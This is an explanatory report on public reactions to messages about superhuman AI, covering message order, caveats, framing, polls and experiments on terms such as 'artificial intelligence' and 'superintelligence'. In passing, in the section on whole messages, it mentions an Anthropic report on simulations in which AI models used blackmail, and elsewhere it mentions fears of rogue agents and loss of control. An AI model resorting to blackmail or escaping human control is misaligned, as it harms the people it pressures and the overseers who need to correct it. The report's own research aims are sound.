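# How listeners react to mentions of superhuman AI, and what message order and framing change

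## What does it mean to lose a listener at the first words?

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at most or all mental tasks. Researchers, company heads, politicians and campaigners now discuss it in public, and most of their claims have limits. For example, they may say that such AI has some probability of arriving within a given number of years if present trends hold. A qualification is any later statement that limits a claim, whether a caveat, a probability, a condition or a definition.

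Some of these speakers report that listeners reject the message before hearing its qualifications. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that a message as stark as the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may catch attention, but most of the public will probably dismiss it. The blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, recalls that the audience laughed at a book talk by a left-wing critic of the technology industry when he asked why activists worried about human extinction and protesters against data centres have so little to do with each other. Common advice is to begin with something more familiar and bring in superhuman AI later, though other campaigners think it better to speak openly from the start.

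Psychologists have studied message order for about a century, including whether what people hear first (the primacy effect) or last (the recency effect) influences them more. Research on messages about AI is only a few years old.

### One message in two orders

Here is a short message about superhuman AI, with the name first and the caveat last.

> Superintelligence could arrive within ten years. The word means AI that far outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field. Computers already beat the best human players at the board game Go. Experts disagree about how far AI will get, and how soon.

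The same content can start from the board game.

> Computers already beat the best human players at the board game Go. Experts disagree about how far AI will get and how soon. Within ten years it could far outdo the best human minds in nearly every field, a level called superintelligence.

Go is a useful opening because many people remember the news and the story hints at the conclusion. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest, according to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to AI as an extinction threat.

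Anyone who expects the version with Go first to do better relies on three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The trigger claim is that an early word such as "superintelligence" leads listeners to reject the message. The blocking claim is that this rejection keeps them from taking later qualifications into account. The remedy claim is that a different order or wording would avoid losing them.

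An experimenter could test for trigger and blocking by randomly assigning people to four groups. Two groups read a single sentence about what could arrive within ten years. One group's sentence uses the word "superintelligence", and the other's uses a plain description, "AI that far outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field". The other two groups read the same two sentences, each followed by the caveat about expert disagreement. Everyone then rates how seriously governments should take the possibility. If, without the caveat, ratings are lower after the word than after the description, the trigger claim holds. The blocking claim holds only if the caveat also changes the rating less after the word than after the description. If the word lowers the rating but the caveat changes both ratings equally, readers still took the caveat into account.

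Testing the remedy claim requires comparing whole messages, and the claim can fail even if the trigger and the blocking are both real. Readers of the Go version might reject the message two sentences later, when they reach the superhuman part, and some might feel that the speaker had led them there by a trick. Even if the Go version did better, the comparison wouldn't show what had helped, because that version also puts the description before the name and the caveat before the claim, and starts from a concrete case, in addition to changing the order.

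### How a qualification fails

A listener can disagree with a message without being lost. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Matt O'Shaughnessy (2023) called superintelligence "sci-fi-esque" in his first sentence. He then examined the assumptions behind it one at a time: that more data and computing power would keep producing better systems, that companies could go on paying for them, and that statistical methods could reach the breadth of human intelligence. He was unpersuaded and recommended that governments attend to nearer problems. A poll that records only agreement and disagreement would not distinguish him from someone who stopped listening at the first word.

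Among listeners who do not weigh the argument, the caveat "experts disagree about how far AI will get, and how soon" can fail in several ways. Some listeners stop paying attention before they reach it, like a reader who scrolls on or a dinner guest who stops listening, and could not repeat it a minute later. Others could repeat it accurately, but it does not change their opinion of the message. Still others reinterpret it to fit their first impression. To someone who has already decided that the speaker is exaggerating, "experts disagree" can sound like a retreat, or like proof that nobody knows anything.

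Reinterpretation is easiest to see in people who have already decided why anyone would talk this way. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the writer Philip Ball calls the prospect of AI destroying humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. Paris Marx, the author whose talk Wennerberg attended, has likewise described apocalypse scenarios as a science-fiction storyline that makes the companies' products look powerful and their ordinary harms look small. Someone with such a view can hear a company researcher admit uncertainty and take the admission as part of the sales pitch.

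Each way of losing a listener calls for a different remedy. If listeners leave before the caveat, the speaker can move it forward or shorten the message. Those changes will do little for listeners who hear the caveat but give it no weight, and for those who distrust the speaker's motives, a different speaker may matter more than a different order. A single question about agreement at the end cannot distinguish these cases, but researchers can tell them apart by asking what people remember of the message, comparing ratings with and without the caveat, and asking what people took the caveat to mean.

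Qualifications can also do harm. Wennerberg complains that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris buried an alarming estimate "within paragraphs of dry qualifiers". Shlegeris had put the chance at maybe 20% that within a year misaligned AI would have ended normal life for his readers, by death, enslavement or collateral damage. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and Wennerberg objects that he announced it like a "fun little factoid". These are one reader's impressions of two posts, but they suggest that listeners can miss a claim surrounded by caveats, as well as caveats that come after an alarming claim.

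### Superhuman AI, superintelligence, AGI and existential risk

Superhuman AI is the broadest term for AI that exceeds people. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Bensinger and colleagues define it as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. A system that beat the best humans at most mental tasks by a small margin would therefore be superhuman but not a superintelligence.

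AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a person across most tasks, though definitions vary. Bensinger and colleagues describe the leading companies' goal similarly, as AI general enough to do anything a human can do, and expect superintelligence to follow soon after. Someone who replaces "superintelligence" with "AGI" to sound more moderate is therefore also describing a less capable AI.

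Existential risk, by contrast, refers to possible consequences, namely human extinction or the permanent loss of control over humanity's future. A listener can believe that superintelligence is coming but think it harmless, or find it frightening but think it centuries away. Trippenbach and colleagues' argument about stark messages concerns talk of death, so it does not show how people would react to the word "superintelligence" in a hopeful speech about medicine.

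In the United States the word now has a second meaning. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Lauren Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Software that recommends films fits that definition. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for models that reach, or come close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". An American who hears the word in December 2026 may think of a chatbot, a machine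 beyond human control or the president's order, so pollsters should be careful when comparing answers from before and after the change.

### Two kinds of framing

A framing effect occurs when how a speaker words an issue, or which aspect of it they stress, changes people's judgement. Researchers usually distinguish two kinds. Equivalence framing states the same facts in different words. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die. Emphasis framing changes which facts the audience hears about.

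Both kinds appear in research on AI messages. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording by giving 815 people passages about language models or recommendation systems, with or without language that attributes human abilities to machines. Trippenbach and colleagues propose changing the emphasis by talking about jobs and children instead of extinction. Many other emphases are possible. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites earlier work that found four narratives in the news: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of risks, and effective accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster.

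Changing the emphasis of a message can get people to listen, but they may then hear a different message from the one intended. Coming to worry about chatbots and children does not give a parent a view about machines that outdo the best human minds, so a campaigner who wanted to discuss those machines still has to raise the subject. Even changing the wording is seldom perfectly neutral, because "superintelligence" and "AI that far outdoes the best human minds" have different associations. Changing only the order is neither kind of framing, because the audience gets the same sentences in a different sequence.

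### Turing and Good expected disbelief

Worry about how listeners will react to superhuman AI is older than the current terms for it. The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) in effect used the order of the Go message in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on its Third Programme on 15 May 1951. He began with a phrase his audience knew, the "mechanical brain", which he said most scientists probably regarded as a newspaper stunt. He then gave his reservations, saying that a computer imitating the human brain would probably need at least a hundred times the storage of the Manchester machine of the day, and that nobody knew how to program it. He waited until near the end to say that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?"

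In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that the man in the street, on hearing what computers could already do, might "prefer simply to disbelieve what he has heard". He thought many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine for no rational reason, but "simply because they do not like the idea". He also noted that speakers on the subject customarily offered "a grain of comfort" by naming some human trait that they said no machine could ever imitate. He declined to do this because he believed that no such limit existed.

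The statistician I. J. Good preferred to start boldly. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) recalled that when Turing first wrote on whether computers could think, most scientists denied that intelligent machines were feasible. He guessed that machines able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978, and added two paragraphs later that his expectations might be wrong. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) opened with a stronger claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He defined this as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that it could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

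Good foresaw that his remarks "might appear fanciful to some readers", but they seemed "very real and urgent" to him. He found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. His example of a listener who missed it was B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought that Bowden, a highly intelligent person, had overlooked what would happen after the machine reached a human level. He did not accuse Bowden of recoiling from the idea.

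Neither man measured anyone's reaction, and both favoured the ideas they expected others to resist, so their remarks show only that the expectation of resistance is old. Neither used the word "superintelligence" in these texts, which is slight evidence against blaming resistance on the word alone. The doubters also had a point about dates. Good's machines had not arrived by the end of 1978, or by the end of the twentieth century, by which time he had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not.

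Some later quotations of Good and Turing leave out their qualifications. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence before that condition. A few sentences into his warning, Turing added "if it comes at all" and called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". Yorick Wilks (2019), in his Gresham College lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, omitted both phrases but kept the words about anxiety that follow them.

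## Do people dismiss the idea of superhuman AI when they hear it?

Most Americans tell pollsters they worry that AI could threaten human survival, and few rule it out. Seventy-five years ago, Turing expected ordinary people to disbelieve what they heard about thinking machines. People who read or hear a whole message about the danger from AI tend to end up somewhat more worried than before. This evidence comes from research on AI, not from older research on persuasion. Its main weakness is that it leaves out people who would have stopped listening.

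### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

The research firm Public First asked a blunter question for the news site Politico, in an online poll from 13 to 15 September. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), 17% of respondents thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% saw a small one, 7% denied the risk, and 15% could not answer. Sputnik, a Russian state agency, gives the answers in Chinese, so the English options may have differed slightly. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans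 see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a similar result, with about two-thirds of respondents seeing at least a moderate risk.

Both polls followed alarming news. Quinnipiac mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and Sputnik mentions two Anthropic employees who had just put the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years at 10%. Some of the worry may therefore be temporary, but worry was already common before 2026. When Monmouth University asked people how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, 44% were very or somewhat worried in 2015 and 55% in early 2023. Quinnipiac found 73% on a similar question, so worry has probably grown. It is hard to say by how much because the questions were worded differently.

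People could threaten human survival by using AI as a weapon, even without superhuman AI, and many Americans seem to have that in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it.

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey that asked about superhuman AI more directly. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered US voters at the end of September. It defined superintelligent AI as a system that outsmarts people in almost every way, for example in science, strategy and persuasion. 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it if someone did.

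Most respondents were at least willing to give an opinion on the idea, but neither answer shows that voters expect such AI to arrive. A person can oppose building a machine they think is impossible, and respondents had to suppose that it exists to answer the question about control. They also received the definition together with the name, so their answers cannot show how people react to the word "superintelligence" alone.

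Other autumn polls asked about the speed of development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast" in an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll released on 8 October. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. They were also optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

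Support for a halt depends on the other options in the poll. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed with pausing work on more advanced systems and 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who back a pause in a two-way choice might prefer a milder option if offered one.

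These polls make it hard to argue that most Americans find the danger absurd. But they are a poor test of the trigger claim, that an early word such as "superintelligence" makes listeners reject a message. A poll question is short and isn't meant to persuade. Answering "somewhat concerned" also commits the respondent to nothing, so someone who would roll their eyes at a speaker could still choose it.

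### Why some people rejected the extinction statement in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers and company heads had signed. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about the statement, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

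*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two other samples with different results. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed, while in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% did.

Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers in their own words. The researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into categories, and one explanation could fall into several.

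| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Only about ten of the 342 people gave as a reason that the idea sounded like science fiction, though speakers often worry about this reaction. About 80 people, or 7% of the whole sample of 1,101, came closest to plain dismissal by asserting that AI would not cause extinction, usually with little explanation. Some of them still thought that AI posed other risks worth worrying about.

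The most common objection was that other problems were more urgent. The statement put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to the comparison. Others named climate change, which the statement left out. Someone who thinks nuclear war is more urgent has considered the claim and might still support action on AI. Among people below the median age of 30, 43% raised other priorities, compared with 28% of those above it.

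People who answered "not yet" often treated the weakness of AI at the time as reason enough not to act, without discussing how fast it might improve. The percentages describe only the doubters of 2023, and this objection may have lost force since then. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems have since become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted.

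Rethink Priorities acknowledged that people don't always know why they believe something. Someone who recoiled at the word "extinction" might look for a respectable reason afterwards and write that climate change matters more. The answers show which objections people are willing to give, but they cannot rule out that an immediate reaction came first.

People can also disagree with the statement and still think extinction is possible. In a separate survey, Rethink Priorities asked respondents how likely AI is to cause extinction. The median answer was 15%, and 13% of respondents answered zero.

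### How whole messages change people's views

A speaker's audience hears more than one sentence. Several researchers have given people longer messages about AI and measured their opinions afterwards.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 research note, describes an early experiment within a nationally representative US survey. Some participants read a text presenting AI as social progress, and others read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Those who read about progress supported AI more. This difference alone doesn't show whether the hopeful text raised support or the gloomy one lowered it, but readers of the gloomy text did not defend AI more strongly than the others in response.

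The largest study of extinction messages is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with their opening text. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate harms, and a third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the comparison.

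Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. Readers of the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe higher than the control group did, which suggests that the headlines did not make most readers dismiss the danger. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the difference was 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

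This effect is small, about a quarter of one step on the shorter scale. It is also an average, so some readers could have moved the other way. For example, if 40% of readers had gone up by one point and 12% had gone down by one, the average would still have risen by 0.28. The experiments are therefore evidence against a general backlash, but they don't rule out a backlash among a minority of readers.

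The participants doubted that a catastrophe would happen more than they doubted that it would be serious. In the third experiment, they rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms and thought AI was less capable of causing them, but they expected either to have a similar impact if it occurred. A speaker addressing such listeners would need to explain why a catastrophe might happen more than how bad it would be.

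Hoes and Gilardi designed the study to test the common criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of 10, but the drop narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

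Hou and colleagues tested a much longer message. Their study mainly compared passages with and without human-like descriptions of AI, but they also wanted to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views. An experiment by Palm and colleagues, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, had suggested that emphasising risk could change them. Hou and colleagues therefore gave another group a "Doomsday" packet, seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles: an overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety, a newspaper feature about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models had used blackmail.

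The 97 people included in the analysis filled in a survey before and after reading. Their average rating of AI's effect on society, on a five-point scale where higher means more positive, fell from 2.25 to 1.85. Their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The statistical evidence was very strong for the first change and strong for the second. Both ratings rose slightly in the four groups that read neutral explanations of AI, so taking the survey twice is less likely to have caused the falls.

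Fear of losing control is closer to the subject of superhuman AI, but the before-and-after test of it was inconclusive because the statements changed between the two surveys. The first survey included the statement that AI systems can influence people's opinions, which is easy to accept, while the second included one that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement among the Doomsday readers fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07. In the other four groups, which had started from almost the same level, it fell much further, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points. The Doomsday readers therefore accepted the harsher statements more readily, which suggests that the packet made loss of control seem more plausible.

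In both studies people read on a screen. Kestin and Soares instead surveyed a live audience, at a book talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

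Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely without interference. They chose from seven ranges. Among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares could match across both surveys, the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Of the others, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments shifted most, with 9 raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered theirs.

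A blunt message with a stark title therefore did not put these newcomers off, but they had chosen to attend an evening talk on the subject. Their median estimate before the talk was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. The study had no control group, and Soares, who gave the talk, helped write it. Some people may also have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to, although the survey was anonymous.

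### People who would have walked away

The results of all these studies come only from people who stayed in them. Hoes and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, and so did Hou and colleagues. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 for a session that took 38 minutes on average. They also tested participants on each article and dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. A reader who gave up on the Doomsday packet after the first paragraph would probably have failed the test and been excluded from the results.

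Of the 100 people who received the packet, 97 passed the test, a higher share than in any of the other groups, where between 81% and 96% did. The articles and questions differed, so this doesn't prove that people read frightening texts more carefully, but it does show that paid readers can follow several pages about catastrophic AI. If some listeners miss later qualifications because they stop paying attention, money and a test may be enough to keep them attentive, though a speaker at a dinner table or someone posting on social media can't use either.

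People at the Harvard talk were free to leave. About 180 came and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of those 129 do not appear in the second. Some may have lost interest in the survey or had to be elsewhere, and others may have left because they found the argument ridiculous. The matched results don't show how many people had each reason. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave, the average change among those who stayed would overstate the talk's effect.

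An experiment could directly measure how many readers a text loses by opening with superintelligence. Researchers could let people stop reading whenever they liked, record the sentence where they stopped, and compare the results with those for a version that opens differently. They would also need to ask people who stopped early what they thought of the message, since some may have been bored rather than unconvinced.

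The studies also leave the blocking claim open, because neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Hou and colleagues compared messages with and without a caveat. Their participants became more worried on some measures, but that doesn't show whether they also took in the limits of what they had read.

### Why people can worry about AI and still rank it low

Weak public pressure may be due to low salience, meaning that people rank the issue low among the problems they care about. Campaigners sometimes conclude instead that people do not believe the warnings.

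The Seismic Foundation, a group that studies public opinion on AI, found in June 2025 that many people worry about AI but give it low priority. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people, in Seismic's survey and in others, say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But when people ranked the problems facing them, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others.

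The two results are consistent because the questions differ. When asked about AI alone, people can say they are concerned, and they could say the same about twenty other problems, but in a ranking they have to choose between them. A father who is somewhat concerned about uncontrollable AI may be more concerned about his rent, his daughter's anxiety and a war on the news, so he can truthfully say that AI concerns him and still rank it below the others. The people who told Rethink Priorities that other problems mattered more were making the same kind of comparison.

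Trippenbach and colleagues give a less charitable explanation, arguing that people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced. They point out that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced mass mobilisation, and that few people searched the web for "AI extinction". People may have dismissed the warnings, but they may equally have believed them and done nothing. There is also no comparison country where nobody issued warnings, so the low ranking cannot show that the warnings failed. The group's MaxDiff test, in which extinction messages came last, measures which messages people find most compelling, not which ones they believe.

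Their survey also suggests that people think about AI partly in terms of other problems. In the five countries, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Someone who ranks unemployment above AI may be thinking of AI when they do so. If so, the ranking understates how important AI is to them.

A Swedish follow-up had similar results. The think tank Futurion (2026) asked Swedes how they expected AI to change various social problems within five years. They saw war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems, and expected AI to make both worse. They were most pessimistic about AI's effect on disinformation and unemployment. Health care was one of the few areas where they expected AI to help.

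AI may also be rising among people's concerns. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, report a June 2026 Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. Public First asked about the next five years and covered more countries than Seismic did, so we can't tell from the two surveys how much opinion changed in the year between them.

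## Does the choice of name change the reaction?

A name can change how people picture a piece of software and, in some settings, how much they trust it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether "superintelligence" puts listeners off more than another name for the same idea. The headlines and articles that made readers more worried about AI can't answer this question because they gave readers new content as well as new words. To isolate the effect of a name, researchers have to change only the name. Several have done this with everyday terms such as "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "algorithm".

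### What people picture when they read "artificial intelligence"

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments, mostly with people in the United Kingdom. In the first, each of 397 participants saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "computer program" or "sophisticated statistical model", and no other information about the system. They then rated the system on six properties, including how familiar it was and whether humans could control it.

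The term affected all six ratings. The table shows what percentage of the variation between participants the term explained. At 100%, everyone who saw the same term would have given the same rating, and at 0%, every term would have had the same average.

| Property | Variation explained by the term | How "artificial intelligence" compared |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% | Less familiar than "computer" or "algorithm", more than "robot" |
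| Tangibility | 36% | Harder to picture than "computer" or "robot", easier than "algorithm" |
| Competence | 18% | More capable than "algorithm" or "machine learning" |
| Controllability | 14% | Less controllable than "computer", "computer program" or "robot" |
| Human-likeness | 14% | More human-like than most other terms |
| Complexity | 11% | More complex than "computer" or "automated system" |

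It is unsurprising that people find a computer easier to picture than a statistical model, because the word "computer" refers to a physical object. The result for control matters more for warnings about AI. Participants thought artificial intelligence was harder to control than even a robot, although they knew nothing about any particular system.

These impressions did not carry over when Langer and colleagues asked the same participants whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 specific tasks, such as predicting the weather or evaluating job interviews. No term received significantly different ratings from "artificial intelligence", and the largest gap was 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Ratings varied far more by task, and people rated systems 1.73 points lower at diagnosing mental illness than at identifying faces.

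Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led participants to treat every term as simply "not a human". If they are right, when a speaker describes AI as outdoing the best human minds, the comparison may affect listeners more than the term does. But the experiment covered only ordinary tasks.

Ragot and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, looked at anxiety instead. They first collected words related to AI in a study with 705 participants, then tested with 552 participants how such terms affected anxiety about AI. The wording had an effect, and people viewed computers more favourably than robots or new technologies. A speaker who wants to sound less alarming could therefore talk about computers, as Turing did in 1951, but listeners who picture an ordinary laptop may not see what there is to worry about.

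### How much a name changes trust depends on the task

In their second experiment, Langer and colleagues gave 622 participants a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a decision-maker assigned him to check a machine part in a factory. In the other, the decision-maker evaluated his telephone calls with customers. Within each version, only the decision-maker's name varied, between "a manager" and six terms for a machine or software. Participants rated fairness and trust on seven-point scales.

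When the system evaluated Chris's calls, its average fairness rating ranged from 3.00 to 4.05 depending on the term, and its average trust rating from 2.48 to 3.67. For the factory job the ranges were narrower, from 5.56 to 5.91 for fairness and from 4.60 to 5.28 for trust. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people pay more attention to the name when the use of a machine surprises them or seems questionable. Many people would find a machine that outdoes every human more surprising than scheduling software, so its name might affect their reactions more.

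"Sophisticated statistical model" got the highest fairness and trust ratings of any term for evaluating calls, but the lowest for assigning factory work. The choice of term had no effect on a third measure, seven questions about whether the procedure was just.

Langer and colleagues argue that a researcher's choice of term can change a study's conclusion. An earlier experiment by Lee, which used the word "algorithm", had found no significant difference in trust between software and a manager assigning factory work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" and two other terms, participants trusted the system significantly less than the manager. Because Lee also used "algorithm", the name can't fully explain why the two studies disagree.

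### Where the wording made little difference

The choice of name made little difference to answers on a policy question. In a survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019, researchers asked whether a technology needs careful management, and randomly called it "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots". On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement was 1.49 for "AI". It was 0.03 points lower for "AI and robots" and 0.09 points lower for "robots", and neither difference was statistically significant.

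Respondents thought some of these names meant different things. The researchers also asked which of ten technologies, from Google Search to factory robots, use "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". The term changed the answers for nine of the ten. So people can picture different machines and still agree that someone should manage them carefully. Agreement was also so high that a more alarming name could hardly have raised it.

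The survey question closest to superhuman AI was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. On a five-point scale, average support for developing it was almost exactly neutral, 0.24 points lower than the slightly favourable average for developing AI. But respondents were judging a more capable technology as well as a different name, so the drop does not show that the name put them off.

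Hou and colleagues wrote two versions of whole articles, with the same content but different wording. In their main experiment, 718 people read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. In one passage, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Critics of human-like language argue that it misleads the public about what AI can do.

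The researchers measured how far each group's views changed on 13 points, including responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs and safety testing. They used Bayes factors, which can give evidence that an effect is absent, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one. When they combined the data for both technologies, the results favoured little or no difference between the versions on 12 points. The result was inconclusive on the other point, whether AI would become as good as human teachers. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on that point, but with so many comparisons, one weak result could easily be chance.

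The "Doomsday" packet in the same study did change some of the participants' views. Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to a text's subject than to its style. They add that small effects could still build up over months of reading about AI.

These results may be compatible with Langer and colleagues' because the participants had different amounts of information. Langer and colleagues gave theirs a name and at most a few sentences, while Hou and colleagues gave theirs several pages. Langer and colleagues argue that people rely on a name when they know little else about a system, and that specific information, such as how often its predictions are correct, might weaken the name's influence. Nobody has tested this by varying both the name and the amount of information. The studies also differ in that Hou and colleagues changed the descriptions of a technology rather than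 its name.

If Langer and colleagues are right, a name matters most at the start of a message. The first mention of superintelligence would then be risky, but the name would matter less and less to listeners who stay for an explanation.

### Nobody has compared the names for superhuman AI

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to the terms "superintelligence", "AGI" or "smarter-than-human AI" and compared their reactions. The trigger claim, that such a word makes listeners reject a message, has therefore not been tested directly. Existing experiments make it plausible that the word affects first impressions, but they don't show in which direction.

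A grand name might even attract listeners. Langer and colleagues speculate that the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* would have received less public attention as guidelines for "Trustworthy Computer Programs". They did not measure attention or whether anyone wanted to hear more, but their guess is a reason not to assume that the plainest name keeps the most listeners.

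The missing experiment would also be harder to design than theirs. People who react more calmly to "AGI" than to "superintelligence" may be reacting to the idea of a less capable machine rather than to the name. Researchers could control for this by giving every name the same definition, but the name probably has a smaller effect on people who have read a definition. They would therefore need to test the names both with and without it.

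### Why speakers changed their names for the idea

Organisations and writers have changed their term for superhuman AI, or their own names, several times without evidence on whether the name changes listeners' reactions. Most of the reasons they gave were about branding or precision, not about the old name putting listeners off.

Until January 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was called the Singularity Institute. "The singularity" refers to a point after which machines smarter than people would make the future impossible to foresee. The institute had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to a separate organisation called Singularity University, and its announcement said it had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. The change is therefore weak evidence about how audiences reacted to the word "singularity".

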